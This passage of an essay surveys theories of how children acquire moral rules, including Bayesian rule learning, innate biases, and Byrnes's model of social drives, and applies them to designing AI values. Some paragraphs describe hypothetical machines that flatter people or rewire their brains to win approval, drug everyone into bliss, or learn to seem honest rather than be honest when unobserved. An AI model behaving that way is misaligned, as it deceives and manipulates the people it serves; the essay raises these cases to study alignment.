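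That condition is doubtful. May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions and side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can accept this, since his learner will adopt a wide rule wherever the evidence supports one. But then the theory works only if adults excuse side effects in just those areas where people's judgments later follow the means principle. It also predicts that children whose parents are strict about carelessness should draw the distinction less sharply, which researchers could test.

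A second difficulty is that the means principle is not the narrowest rule that fits a small child's experience. Much of what gets small children into trouble is hitting, shoving and grabbing, so "do not harm people with your bare hands" would fit most of their scoldings and cover fewer cases than the means principle. By the size principle, a learner should therefore prefer it. This partly helps Nichols, since physical contact mattered so much in the boxcar stories. But even when nobody touched the victim, people judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, which a learner who had settled on the bare-hands rule would not do.

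There is also no obvious point at which the narrowing should stop. "Do not hit people in the kitchen" is narrower than "do not hit people". If every logically possible rule had the same prior, the most probable rule would be the one that covers only the cases the child has already seen. Partington and colleagues take this point from research on word learning and rightly conclude that the size principle works only with a prior that favours some wider rules. Nichols's learner therefore needs a bias as much as Mikhail's does.

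### Rules that cover only one group

Many rules apply to some people and not others. Partington and colleagues cite a report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A common explanation is that people have a tribal bias, which leads them to automatically take a group's habits to be rules for that group. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, for instance, children heard that imaginary creatures called Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another, and most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the kind Hibbles eat.

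The size principle offers a different explanation and makes a prediction that tribal bias does not. It would be a striking coincidence for all the known rule-breakers to belong to one small group, but hardly surprising if nearly everybody belonged to that group. Partington and colleagues tested this on their invented island with 480 adults recruited online. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that labelled four ribbon-wearers from one group as rule-breakers, then judged other islanders, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group. The researchers varied the size of the rule-breakers' group and kept the habits of both groups the same.

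| Rule-breakers' group as a share of the island | Probability that the rule covers everyone, according to the model | How often adults applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The model's figures follow from the formula with equal priors. At 80 percent, for example, four violations favour the narrow rule by 1 to 0.8⁴, or 1 to 0.41, so the wide rule has a probability of 29 percent.

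Adults moved in the predicted direction, and a bias triggered by the mere existence of two groups can't explain why. But they moved much less than the model did, and no single starting preference for rules that cover everyone fits these numbers. To match the adults' answers, the model would need starting odds in favor of the wide rule of more than 200 to 1 in the first row, about 10 to 1 in the second and about 2 to 1 in the third. The adults look more like a learner who slightly prefers wide rules and treats the four examples as one. With starting odds of 1.4 to 1, such a learner would give 22, 41 and 53 percent. Treating the examples as one would be sensible, since a single video picked out all four rule-breakers and they were hardly independent draws. Participants may also have started from very different preferences, which the averages would hide.

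The results for children fit the theory less well. It is supposed to explain how young children learn rules, but the youngest children tested followed it least. Partington and colleagues ran the 20 and 80 percent versions over video calls with 120 children aged five to eight. In the small-group version, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 38 percent of the time, not significantly more often than adults. Five- and six-year-olds did so 66 percent of the time, and their judgments showed no sensitivity to group size. When asked to put the rule into words, children limited it to one group in 45 percent of usable answers in the small-group version, compared with 31 percent in the large-group version, and group size had some effect on even the younger children's wording.

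They also erred in the opposite direction from a tribal bias. Partington and colleagues conclude that learning rules that cover one group does not require such a bias, which seems right. They don't claim that the bias doesn't exist. But their rules were about ribbons and hats, and children may bring different priors to rules about harm. In earlier work they cite, children extended moral rules to outsiders but treated conventions as binding only on the group.

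### Learning what kind of rule to expect

If the size principle needs a prior, an empiricist has to say where the prior comes from. Nichols answers, in part, that people learn it from other rules, through a kind of inference that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described. Suppose you draw marbles from a series of bags and find that every bag holds only one colour. When you then draw a blue marble from a new bag, you will expect the rest to be blue, although one marble by itself is hardly any evidence about a bag. You have learned an overhypothesis, which is a generalisation about what kind of bag to expect. A child could similarly learn what kind of rule to expect.

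This would explain a result that the size principle alone explains poorly. Nichols and colleagues found in 2016 that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. If the wide rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, a single example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw the example.

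A simple model shows how quickly such an expectation can form. Suppose a learner initially considers every possible share of act-based rules equally likely. If k of the first m rules she learns are act-based, the probability that the next one is act-based is (k + 1)/(m + 2). If her first three rules are all act-based, that probability is 80 percent, and if her first twenty are, it is about 95 percent.

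Nativists could say that the expectation is innate. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience can shape it in the three studies of *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*. In the first, some participants learned three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, and others learned three that forbade only producing it. The first group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing. In the second study, learning three such rules had a greater effect than learning one. In the third, participants read either act-based laws or laws that hold people responsible even for accidents. Those who read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

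These studies show that people can form overhypotheses about rules within a single session. They are weaker evidence about where the ordinary bias comes from, because an innate bias could also change with evidence, as any prior short of certainty does. Participants' expectations changed faster than they would in the simple model, where an adult who had learned 200 act-based rules and then met three exceptions would still expect the next rule to be act-based with 98 percent probability. Participants presumably treated the experiment as a setting with its own kind of rules. If so, people keep separate expectations for separate settings, and a child could have one for rules about playground games and another for rules about hurting people.

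People may also learn whether a rule holds everywhere or only locally. May illustrates Nichols's view with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. She can explain the disagreement by concluding that seasons depend on location. Similarly, general agreement that stealing is wrong suggests a universal rule, and disagreement over marrying cousins suggests a local one. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report several experiments in which people used consensus as evidence in this way.

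### Learning that whatever is not forbidden is allowed

Children are told whether some acts are allowed, but not all, so they need a default for the rest. In Mikhail's moral grammar, the default is the Principle of Natural Liberty, which permits whatever no rule forbids. The opposite default, Residual Prohibition, forbids whatever no rule permits. Nichols thinks children can work out which default applies from the way adults teach.

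The pupil assumes that the teacher knows the rules and is trying to be as informative as possible. If nearly everything in the house is allowed, it is efficient to list the few exceptions. If nearly everything is off limits, as in a museum, it is easier to list what visitors may touch. A list of prohibitions therefore suggests that everything else is allowed, while a list of permissions suggests that everything else is forbidden. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted this pattern and found it in several experiments. Participants who had learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that a new act was allowed, though less so if the act might be harmful.

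Nichols and Mikhail later studied the question together in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023). Eighty adults read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half read that mice were allowed in the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that mice must not go into either. They then rated whether a mouse called Marky could go into the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average was 1.9 after the two permissions and 5.7 after the two prohibitions, even though neither pair of rules mentions the green barn.

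Stegall and colleagues gave 103 children aged four to six a simpler version. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said that Marky could go into the green barn. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said that he couldn't, a result just short of statistical significance. A third group heard that mice have to go into the red and yellow barns, and 23 of these 33 children thought the green barn was off limits. The 40 adults who read the equivalent rules tended to think it was allowed, as if a mouse that had gone into the required barns could also go into others.

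Among children who had learned prohibitions, the older ones were more likely to infer that the green barn was allowed. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which reports on 115 adults and 120 children of the same ages, found that children who had learned prohibitions stayed restrictive until the age of five. A liberty principle that was innate and active from the start would not produce this pattern, though one that matures later, like adult teeth, could. The recordings of British mothers suggest how experience might contribute. When the mothers told two-year-olds what they could do, they often did so to restrict them, presumably by saying something like "you can play with this one" when the child was reaching for something else. With older children, they mostly used such statements to give actual permission. A small child may therefore have good reason to hear most talk about rules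 as a restriction.

### Adults who make rules easy to learn

The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that nativists underestimate the help children get. In his view, adults arrange children's surroundings so that the community's norms are easy to learn. They tell stories in which the wrongdoer suffers for it, let children practise under supervision, and state some rules outright. Parents may negotiate over bedtime but not over biting, which shows a child which rule matters more. Earlier generations also worked out ways of teaching that later ones could copy. If he is right, some of the bias that nativists attribute to the child's mind could lie in her surroundings.

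Arranging examples for a learner weakens the claim that her evidence is poor, but it makes her task easier only if the arrangement suits the way she learns. A teacher who picks only very clear, similar cases of a rule will mislead a pupil who takes them for a random sample.

Curated training data pose the same problem for a designer. Suppose developers want a chatbot to refuse to help burglars and write twenty example refusals, all about locks. For a learner that follows the size principle, the examples favour "refuse questions about locks" over a rule twice as wide by 2²⁰, or more than a million to one. Another hundred refusals about locks would make the learner more confident of the wrong rule. A single refusal about an alarm system would eliminate that rule, as would an example in which the chatbot helps a person who is locked out of her own house. Varied examples and permitted cases matter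 more here than the number of refusals.

Developers also can't assume that a neural network will interpret what they leave unsaid as a child or an adult would. Ordinary training on examples doesn't include information about why people chose those examples and left out others. Even if a system did infer that anything not forbidden is allowed, that default is safest when the teacher has thought of all the important prohibitions, and the trainers in Soares's example never thought to forbid cheerful puppets.

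### What nativists can say in reply

Nativists object first that the learner in these models already has the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong, as well as a list of hypotheses to compare. Nichols admits that he does not explain how children acquire these concepts. For most of them this is a minor problem, because children also need the concepts of agent, intention and cause to understand a ball game or a bedtime story, and a bias that serves many subjects is compatible with moral empiricism. The concept of a wrong is harder to account for. A child without it could take "no!" as a sign that her father is about to be unpleasant, and it isn't obvious that any amount of statistical evidence about his behavior would lead her to infer a rule. Nichols holds that people are built to follow rules in general, so he too relies on something innate, though not on anything specific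 to morality.

Another complaint is that the theory shows how children might learn moral rules, not how they do. This is a fair description of the experiments, whose participants already had a working morality. Showing a possible route from the evidence to the rules is a good answer to nativists who claim that no general learner could find one. But nativists usually claim only that such a route is unlikely, and to answer that, empiricists need evidence about what children hear and when their judgments change. The age differences in the island and barn experiments are a start, but the rules involved were about hats and mice, so they are limited evidence of how children learn moral rules.

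The most serious objection seems to be that ordinary people know more than the few simple prohibitions the theory covers. They accept self-defence, duress and honest mistakes as excuses or justifications, and they blame people who take unreasonable risks. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that nativists like Mikhail emphasise distinctions of this sort, including the duty to rescue, and that adults rarely teach them explicitly.

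If nobody ever scolds a child for hitting back, the size principle will favour "do not hit, except in self-defence" over "do not hit". But if she has never been scolded for hitting on a Sunday, it will equally favour "do not hit, except on a Sunday". She must have a prior about what sort of thing excuses people to find the first exception more plausible than the second. The duty to rescue raises a different problem because it forbids allowing something to happen. The more firmly a child has learned to expect act-based rules, the more evidence she needs to accept this duty, and few children see anyone blamed for letting a stranger drown. Negligence requires her to compare the risk someone took with the risk a careful person would have taken, whereas the size principle only chooses between smaller and larger sets of cases.

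None of this proves that such rules are innate. Children might acquire them through an overhypothesis about excuses, if they learn from many small incidents that "I couldn't help it" counts as an excuse and "it was Sunday" does not. May suggests that reinforcement fills in many of the details. Children notice, for example, that people escape punishment for white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much. But nobody has yet shown that a learner could work out the law of self-defence from such incidents, so for now Nichols's theory explains the scope of simple rules much better than their exceptions.

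May's main reservation is that Nichols's learner treats what parents and society call a violation as evidence, and society can be wrong. Partington and colleagues describe troubling group rules as a case of "garbage in, garbage out" and recommend giving learners better evidence. May doubts that this is how people usually improve on what they were taught. In recent decades many Americans of all ages came to accept gay people, and May thinks this was largely because they already loved a child or a friend who then came out. They could not reconcile that love with their general disapproval, and many gave up the disapproval. This is reasoning about consistency, which does not involve the size principle. A machine that learned only by Nichols's method would reproduce its teachers' moral mistakes.

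May nevertheless thinks that the theory could help engineers, because it names specific mechanisms they could build, and that deep learning might learn moral systems as it has learned chess and Go. Building these mechanisms would also test the theory. A fair test would give a machine the concepts Nichols assumes, a general preference for simple rules, and a few years' worth of prohibitions such as "no!" and "don't!", and then ask it whether a child who has been hit may hit back.

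## The case for innate drives instead of innate rules

A child who hears "no!" needs some reason to care. Mikhail's moral grammar would give her moral verdicts but no reason to care about them, and Nichols assumes that people are naturally ready to follow rules. A third position holds that evolution gave people innate drives rather than innate moral rules. These drives are built-in sources of reward or aversion, and they make some norms easier to acquire than others. Food offers a rough parallel. Newborns like sweet tastes and dislike bitter ones, and people in many cultures make sweet foods for celebrations, though nobody is born knowing a recipe.

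### Three models of innate structure

In *Nativism and moral psychology*, Sripada (2008) described three models of how something innate could shape the content of moral norms. In the simple innateness model, particular norms are themselves innate. The principles-and-parameters model, which Hauser and colleagues took from Chomsky, has a few settings that culture determines. Sripada favours the weakest of the three, the innate biases model, in which something in the mind only makes certain norms more likely to arise or spread.

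The main example is incest. In *The evolution of moral belief*, Dale (2022) defends the innate biases model, starting from Edward Westermarck's hypothesis that humans have an innate aversion to sex with close relatives. People can't inspect each other's genes, so the aversion has to rely on a cue, probably having grown up together. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up in the same communal groups. No one told them to avoid each other as partners, yet many studies found no romantic or sexual relationships within a group. Growing up together seems to have triggered the aversion even though the children were unrelated, although Dale acknowledges that other interpretations exist.

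These children had an aversion but no rule. To explain how people get from an aversion to a rule, the model adds an ability to learn norms. Dale takes this ability to be quite general, since people also use it to learn drinking ages and which way to skate around a rink. The aversion then influences which norms people adopt, because a rule against something that already repels most people is easy to teach and obey.

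Even a weak bias, hard to notice within any one family, can have a large effect on a society when children pass on what they learn. In a hypothetical society, children nearly always adopt their parents' view of some practice. Of the children whose parents accept it, 6 percent grow up to condemn it because it repels them. Of the children whose parents condemn it, 2 percent grow up to accept it. Whatever people thought at the start, the share who condemn the practice moves towards 6/(6 + 2), or 75 percent, and covers half the distance in eight or nine generations.

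The model also allows for variation. Dale reports that nearly all recorded societies have some norm against incest, but that the norms differ widely. Bedouins of the Arabian Peninsula encourage marriage between first cousins, while some other peoples forbid marriage within the whole tribe. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, however, cites a 1991 survey in which only 44 percent of societies had a taboo on incest within the immediate family. Part of the discrepancy may come from how researchers count, since people can disapprove of something without having an explicit rule against it. A model compatible with either figure doesn't predict very much. But Dale does say that it would count against the model if a significant share of incest norms turned out to target unrelated people.

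### Morality as a by-product

Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, accepts that innate feelings contribute to morality but denies that this makes morality innate. He counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to that trait. He compares morality with a flea circus trick in which fleas appear to play catch with a tiny ball. The trainer has coated the ball with a chemical that fleas dislike, so each flea that touches it flings it away, often towards another flea. The apparent game results from an innate aversion to the chemical, not an innate ability to play catch.

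Prinz thinks that holding a moral norm involves being disposed to feel guilt or shame after breaking it, and anger, disgust or something similar when others break it. Mouldy bread disgusts people, but nobody feels ashamed of having eaten some by accident or condemns a neighbour who did. People could avoid incest in the same way, without shame or condemnation. To turn the aversion into a taboo, a community has to punish offenders and teach them to be ashamed.

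He explains other moral norms similarly. People enjoy company and dislike seeing their friends hurt, and a society whose members constantly injured one another would fall apart, so rules against harm can develop without being innate. Anger on behalf of a stranger could come from ordinary anger combined with the ability to imagine being in the stranger's place. A society that wants to condemn some sexual practice can stress its resemblance to things that already disgust people.

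| | What is innate | What culture adds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple innateness | Particular moral norms | Details |
| Principles and parameters | A scheme with a few settings | The choice of settings |
| Innate biases | Aversions and preferences, and a general ability to learn norms | The norms themselves |
| Prinz's by-product view | Emotions and abilities that evolved for other purposes | The norms, and the training that makes feelings moral |

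The views in the last two rows are more alike than they look. Sripada and Prinz both trace incest taboos to the aversion, and they disagree mainly about whether to call the taboos innate. Sripada calls a trait innate if it emerges without any specific cultural environment, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For someone building a value learner, the dispute over the word matters less than the shared claim that the innate part consists of feelings.

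Some evidence suggests that feelings can change moral judgments. Prinz describes an experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, who hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an arbitrary word such as "often". The participants then judged characters more harshly when the word appeared in the story, and even condemned some whom other people described positively. This counts against the strong form of moral grammar, which holds that emotion comes only after the judgment, but it doesn't show that every moral judgment needs an emotion.

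Apparent signs of an innate moral sense may also have simpler explanations. Around 1800, the French physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard tested Victor, a boy who had apparently grown up alone in a forest. After Victor had worked well for two hours, Itard scattered his books and dragged him towards the closet where he had previously been locked up. Victor usually submitted to punishment he had earned, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof of a sense of justice. Prinz replies that Itard had already spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, and that even rats can react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward. One boy's reaction can't show whether a sense of justice is innate, but the rats show that such a reaction doesn't require a concept of injustice.

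Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made a better-known argument for a specifically moral ability. They asked people to look for violations of "if-then" statements. Under one rule, teenagers who borrowed a car had to fill up the tank. When told that a tank was not full, 76 percent of participants checked whether the teenager had borrowed the car. When the statement had nothing to do with cheating, typically fewer than a third made the equivalent check. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have an innate mechanism for detecting cheats.

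Prinz objects that the comparison is unfair, because looking for someone who breaks a rule differs from testing whether a generalisation is true. People also do well with rules of prudence, such as unloading any gun kept in the house. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the first objection less damaging, since both tasks involve searching for counterexamples, but wonders whether people simply try harder when they suspect cheating. If so, the innate part could be a motive, and people could be using ordinary reasoning to detect the cheating.

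The same reviewer raises a difficulty for Prinz. When a learned response is useful in every generation, natural selection tends to favour individuals who need less learning to acquire it. Disapproval of brutality and betrayal was presumably useful for a very long time, so why didn't it become innate? One possible answer is that genes cannot specify what the disapproval is about.

### Why genes cannot easily name a concept

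The AI researcher Alex Turner argued for innate drives instead of innate rules in 2022, starting from a problem in AI. Suppose a designer wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the designer can't tell before training which of its internal numbers will represent that concept. She therefore can't write code in advance that rewards the AI according to how many trees it believes there are.

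A similar problem limits what genes can specify in a brain that has not yet learned anything. A person learns the concept of death during her life, and the connections between brain cells that encode it depend on her experience. Turner infers that the genome cannot hard-code a circuit that detects her thoughts about death and makes her afraid. By the same reasoning, it can't hard-code detectors for thoughts about her family, cheating on a partner, or someone else's higher status.

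The genome can connect circuits to the senses, because nerve fibres from the eye or tongue arrive in predictable places. It could build a crude detector for cute faces and attach a reward to it. Turner concludes that the innate contribution to human values is relatively simple, such as reward circuits, the layout of the brain's learning systems and the settings that govern how each region learns. If that is right, a rule such as Mikhail's ban on intentional battery is unlikely to be innate, because it depends on the concepts of intention and consent.

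Turner uses the example of people born blind to argue against the idea that genes could locate concepts because they form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. The brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit connected to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would not detect it. If such a circuit were the reason people care about each other, those born blind would lack an important source of that concern. Turner put the chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at under 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to a colleague, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

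Critics replied that genes don't need to specify where a concept is located in the brain, because a learning process can find the concept if genes can supply a few examples of it. Ducklings show how this might work. They innately tend to follow a large moving thing soon after hatching, and this is normally enough to attach them to their mother, whom they then learn to recognise in detail. But they will also attach themselves to a person who happens to be there, which is a characteristic failure of this method. The kibbutz children look like another case, in which growing up together served as a cue for being siblings.

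This reply shows that genes can indirectly tie a drive to a learned concept, but it also raises the problem of the girl and the toys again. A few moments marked "person present" fit the concepts "people", "faces" and "things that move and make noise". The drive will end up aimed at people only if the learner's other biases favour that concept or later experience corrects the drive's aim.

Another suggestion is that genes bias attention. People may have no innate fear of snakes, only a visual system that picks out snake-like shapes, which gives them more chances to learn to fear snakes. Others point out that animals were regulating hunger, temperature and mating long before they had large brains. Evolution could connect the newer learning systems to these older ones through signals about the state of the body, without having to locate the concept of food or a mate. Turner thought this sounded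 right as an account of how evolution built on existing machinery, but did not see how it made love for one's family easier to specify.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that human values are partly heritable. Identical twins, for example, tend to resemble each other in their social attitudes more than fraternal twins do. If genes can't access learned concepts, it may seem odd that they affect people's opinions. Turner answers that genes can influence values without specifying them, by changing the reward circuits and the learning settings. A gene that made loud noise slightly more unpleasant could make people less fond of nightclubs, and perhaps of protest marches, without encoding anything about either. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, not how genes affect opinions. Miller's evidence therefore rules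 out the view that genes have no effect on values, but it is compatible with Turner's view.

### How a friend's pain could become a reward

If Turner is right, it is puzzling that the thought "my friend is in pain" can hurt. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, makes the most detailed attempt at an explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likens the learning part to a neural network that starts with random internal settings and can learn almost anything. The steering part is mostly innate and supplies the rewards.

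Everything a person understands about the world is in the learning part, as a web of unlabeled patterns. The steering part can't interpret these patterns, yet some of them have to trigger its reactions. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He first illustrates his solution with an easier case, fear of spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector for things that skitter, which causes alarm and pulls the person's attention from a daydream to the spider. A simple learning circuit, which he calls a short-term predictor, then learns which patterns in the cortex come just before the alarm. Because attention has shifted, these patterns are about spiders rather than the daydream. Afterwards the predictor can set off the alarm by itself when someone mentions a spider behind the sofa.

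Feelings about other people need one more trick. Suppose Ada sees her friend Ben fall off a swing:

1. Since birth, Ada's brain has been learning what her own feelings are like. One of her predictors has learned that the pattern for "hurting" goes with real displeasure signals in her steering part. It learns only while she attends to her own body.
2. Ben cries out. Innate detectors for human voices and faces fire, and they switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person".
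3. The signal briefly pulls Ada's attention away from her own body. For a fraction of a second, any pattern for a feeling that is active in her cortex comes from her understanding of Ben.
4. Her predictor responds to the pattern for "hurting" as it always does, by reporting displeasure. Because the signal is on, the steering part registers the displeasure as Ben's.

In this account, the innate parts respond only to faces, voices and a few bodily states, so no circuit has to find the concept of a friend in pain. Social drives can therefore react directly to what others seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. If Ada realises that Ben is looking at a saxophone, her steering part cannot use that information.

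To turn Ben's feeling into a reward for Ada, Byrnes adds two quantities. In simplified form:

reward = f × a × p

Here p is the other person's apparent pleasure, negative for displeasure. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how much the encounter seems to matter. If Ben falls and p is −1, f is +1 and a is 0.5, Ada gets a reward of −0.5 and will want to help. If Ben were her enemy, with f at −1, the same fall would give her a reward of +0.5, and she would enjoy it. People can become friends in this sense for ordinary reasons, such as regularly sharing their food.

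The current form of the theory, in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), distinguishes four rewards. It also explains why people want approval. People react most strongly to someone's feelings when that person turns to face them, makes eye contact or calls their name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about them. So the circuit that makes Ada want Ben to be happy also teaches her to want his approval, because the happiness she reacts to most strongly is usually happiness with her.

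| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting friends to be happy | Approval: wanting friends to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick fights |

This would help fill a gap in Nichols's account, which doesn't explain how a child gets from hearing "no!" to the idea of a wrong. If she has an approval drive, her father's displeasure with her is itself a punishment. Byrnes thinks the drive later generalises to imagined people, and so produces pride and a sense of what kind of person one is. The child might then leave the toy alone even when no one is watching.

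The proposed mechanism is detailed, but the evidence for it is thin. Byrnes is confident about the two-part brain and the predictors, fairly confident about the brief simulation of others' feelings, and calls his specific drives speculative and oversimplified. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the "thinking of another person" signal would be. Rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it, which fits the theory, but he concedes that they might just find a happy squeak rewarding. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still describes the proposal as a sketch. The proposal does show that an innate drive could respond to a learned concept without innate moral rules, which Turner's argument put in doubt.

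The theory also implies that people with the same circuit can end up with different values, depending on when it fires. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact will, on Byrnes's account, care more about being admired than about others' happiness. A designer hoping to copy the drives would therefore have to get the training right as well as the circuit.

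### Writing a reward function for a machine

Byrnes is thinking of a future AI that learns the way the brain does, not of today's language models. Programmers could write any reward function they liked into its source code. He considers this choice the most important opportunity to shape the AI's motives, but says nobody yet knows what to write. He proposes starting from sympathy and approval.

Either drive would be dangerous by itself. A powerful machine driven only to increase people's pleasure might drug everyone into permanent bliss. One driven only to win their approval might flatter them, or alter their brains so that they adored it. In humans, pride and respect for other people's wishes restrain the drive to increase their pleasure. Byrnes believes that some intermediate strength of sympathy would be useful without overriding every other motive, but he doesn't know what that strength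 is.

The machine also needs a way to determine whom to sympathise with. Human detectors for other people are crude, and experience and culture extend or restrict them, so some people care about flies while others don't care about their neighbours. A machine that copied these detectors might ignore real people or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. Soares's cheerful puppets would easily pass a test for smiling faces. Programmers could use much better detectors than the brainstem has, but they would still have to decide what counts as a person.

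Programmers also need to find the machine's concepts of human emotions. They could give it emotions of its own and copy the brain's method, or they could let it watch many videos of people, then search the trained network for the concepts it has formed and label them. Evolution never had the second option, because genes have to act before the brain has learned anything. Byrnes leans towards the second option but sees a dilemma. If programmers keep correcting the machine with new labels, it will eventually meet situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did.

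Machines also differ from children in power. Children grow up among people who can catch them misbehaving, and some human decency may depend on that. Byrnes debated with himself at length whether an approval drive would survive in a machine that nobody could catch. He concluded that the drive could produce a sturdier honesty, rooted in pride, but not automatically. A machine can probably learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, since people react to how honest it seems. He hopes that an innate dislike of confusion could help, because in some people the pleasure of working things out seems to grow into pride in telling the truth. This is a guess about human character, based partly on his own, and it gives engineers little to rely on.

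### Which human drives deserve copying

Evolution selected human drives because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and some of them are unpleasant. Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude and provocation, which is easy to do in the formula by keeping f positive for everyone. He doubts that the machine would lose anything useful, since it could oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But if the machine recognises other people's feelings by means of its own, it might not recognise spite in others if it has never felt any. Byrnes suggests that designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, unless they find some other way for the machine to learn about it.

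A more general doubt comes from the evolutionary debunking argument. Its two premises are that natural selection explains our moral beliefs and that it does not track moral truth. Sharon Street, who defends the argument, accepts that selection would favour true beliefs about where the cliffs are, because false ones get people killed, but she sees no similar reason for it to favour true beliefs about right and wrong. Selection would have made people put their relatives before strangers whether or not they ought to.

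Dale uses the innate biases model to support the first premise, but has to weaken the premise because biases leave plenty of room for culture to shape moral beliefs. The model can show at most that natural selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent. Several other philosophers who have examined the evidence think the premise is probably false. Prinz's by-product view would not completely remove the worry, because moral beliefs that grow out of anger and disgust are still shaped by whatever selected for those emotions.

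This argument applies to kindness as much as to spite. Both helped our ancestors, so a designer can't tell from their origin which one to copy. The argument is also a problem only for people who believe in moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks. Others can keep the drives they approve of on reflection and drop the rest. They will be judging human drives by human values, but it is hard to see what else they could use. For example, many parents would defend their own preference for relatives, but a machine has no children, and few people would want it to put copies of itself first.

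Whatever its origin, sympathy can also give people a reason to question a rule they have learned, as affection did in May's example of changing American attitudes to gay people. A machine that had only learned its teachers' rules would lack that reason. But a machine whose sympathies can overturn its rules might also overturn rules that people want to keep. Byrnes thinks that fixing a value such as the wrongness of torture makes the machine brittle and prevents moral progress, while fixing nothing leaves designers unable to predict what goals it will develop. He leans somewhat reluctantly towards leaving the values open, as they have always been for humans.

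## What infants and young children judge

Moral grammar, statistical learning and innate drives are all accounts of how moral judgment develops in childhood, but much of the evidence for them comes from adults. Young children are a better test because they have had less time to learn. If they draw a moral distinction before they could have been taught it or worked it out from what they hear, something other than learning must have contributed.

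Some distinctions appear early. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that three-year-olds treat moral rules differently from conventions, such as rules about what to wear. *Acting Intentionally and the Side-Effect Effect* (Leslie, Knobe and Cohen, 2006) cites a study in which three-year-olds assigned blame for a false statement according to whether the speaker had lied, made an innocent mistake or been careless. Negligence is hard to explain with Nichols's theory, so children's early grasp of it is striking. But by age three, children may have learned such distinctions from hearing adults make excuses.

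### Trolley stories for preschoolers

In *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children*, Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian (2010) kept the five-to-one numbers of the trolley cases but asked whether it was right to hurt, rather than kill, one person to save five. They ran three experiments with 207 preschoolers and 28 adults. The large majority of children aged three to five thought it right to intervene. They answered differently when intervening would do more harm than good, so they were not simply approving of any intervention.

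Most of the children accepted the intervention only if the agent did not have to touch the victim and he meant the harm to produce the greatest good for the greatest number. Adults in earlier studies gave much the same answers. Neither condition is the means principle, which also rules out using a person from a distance.

In a master's thesis at Rutgers University, Saunders (2010) tested 54 preschoolers for the means principle itself, using age-appropriate trolley dilemmas. The children favoured saving five people when the harm to one person was a foreseen side effect, but not when it was the means of saving the five.

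The classic footbridge case combines the two features, so it can't show which one children care about. The boxcar stories separated the features for adults. To do the same for children, researchers need a story like Evan's, in which the agent uses the victim as a means but only pulls a lever.

Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie returned to the question in 2022 with a study of 200 children, whose mean age was 5.1 years, and concluded that preschoolers do use the means principle. Leslie had also supervised Saunders's thesis, so the case that young children use the principle depends heavily on one research group's work, and a replication by another group would be very valuable.

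The order in which the two effects appear might distinguish the theories. A learner who follows the size principle should start with the bare-hands rule and reach the means principle only after she has heard about other kinds of harm. An innate aversion to hands-on violence would also make contact matter first. But in Mikhail's model both effects come from the same description of the act, so a child who can form that description should show them together. The existing studies can't settle the order because they used different stories and overlapping ages. A study could settle it by testing the same children at three, four and five on stories that vary contact and means separately.

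### From outcomes to intentions

Mikhail's model relies on children working out what an agent intends, but Piaget thought that young children largely ignore intentions. In his best-known example, they consider it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a small one on purpose, while older children say the opposite.

Cushman and colleagues examined this change in 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror. Cliff throws a ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. After each story the researchers asked whether the boy was bad and naughty, and whether he should be punished.

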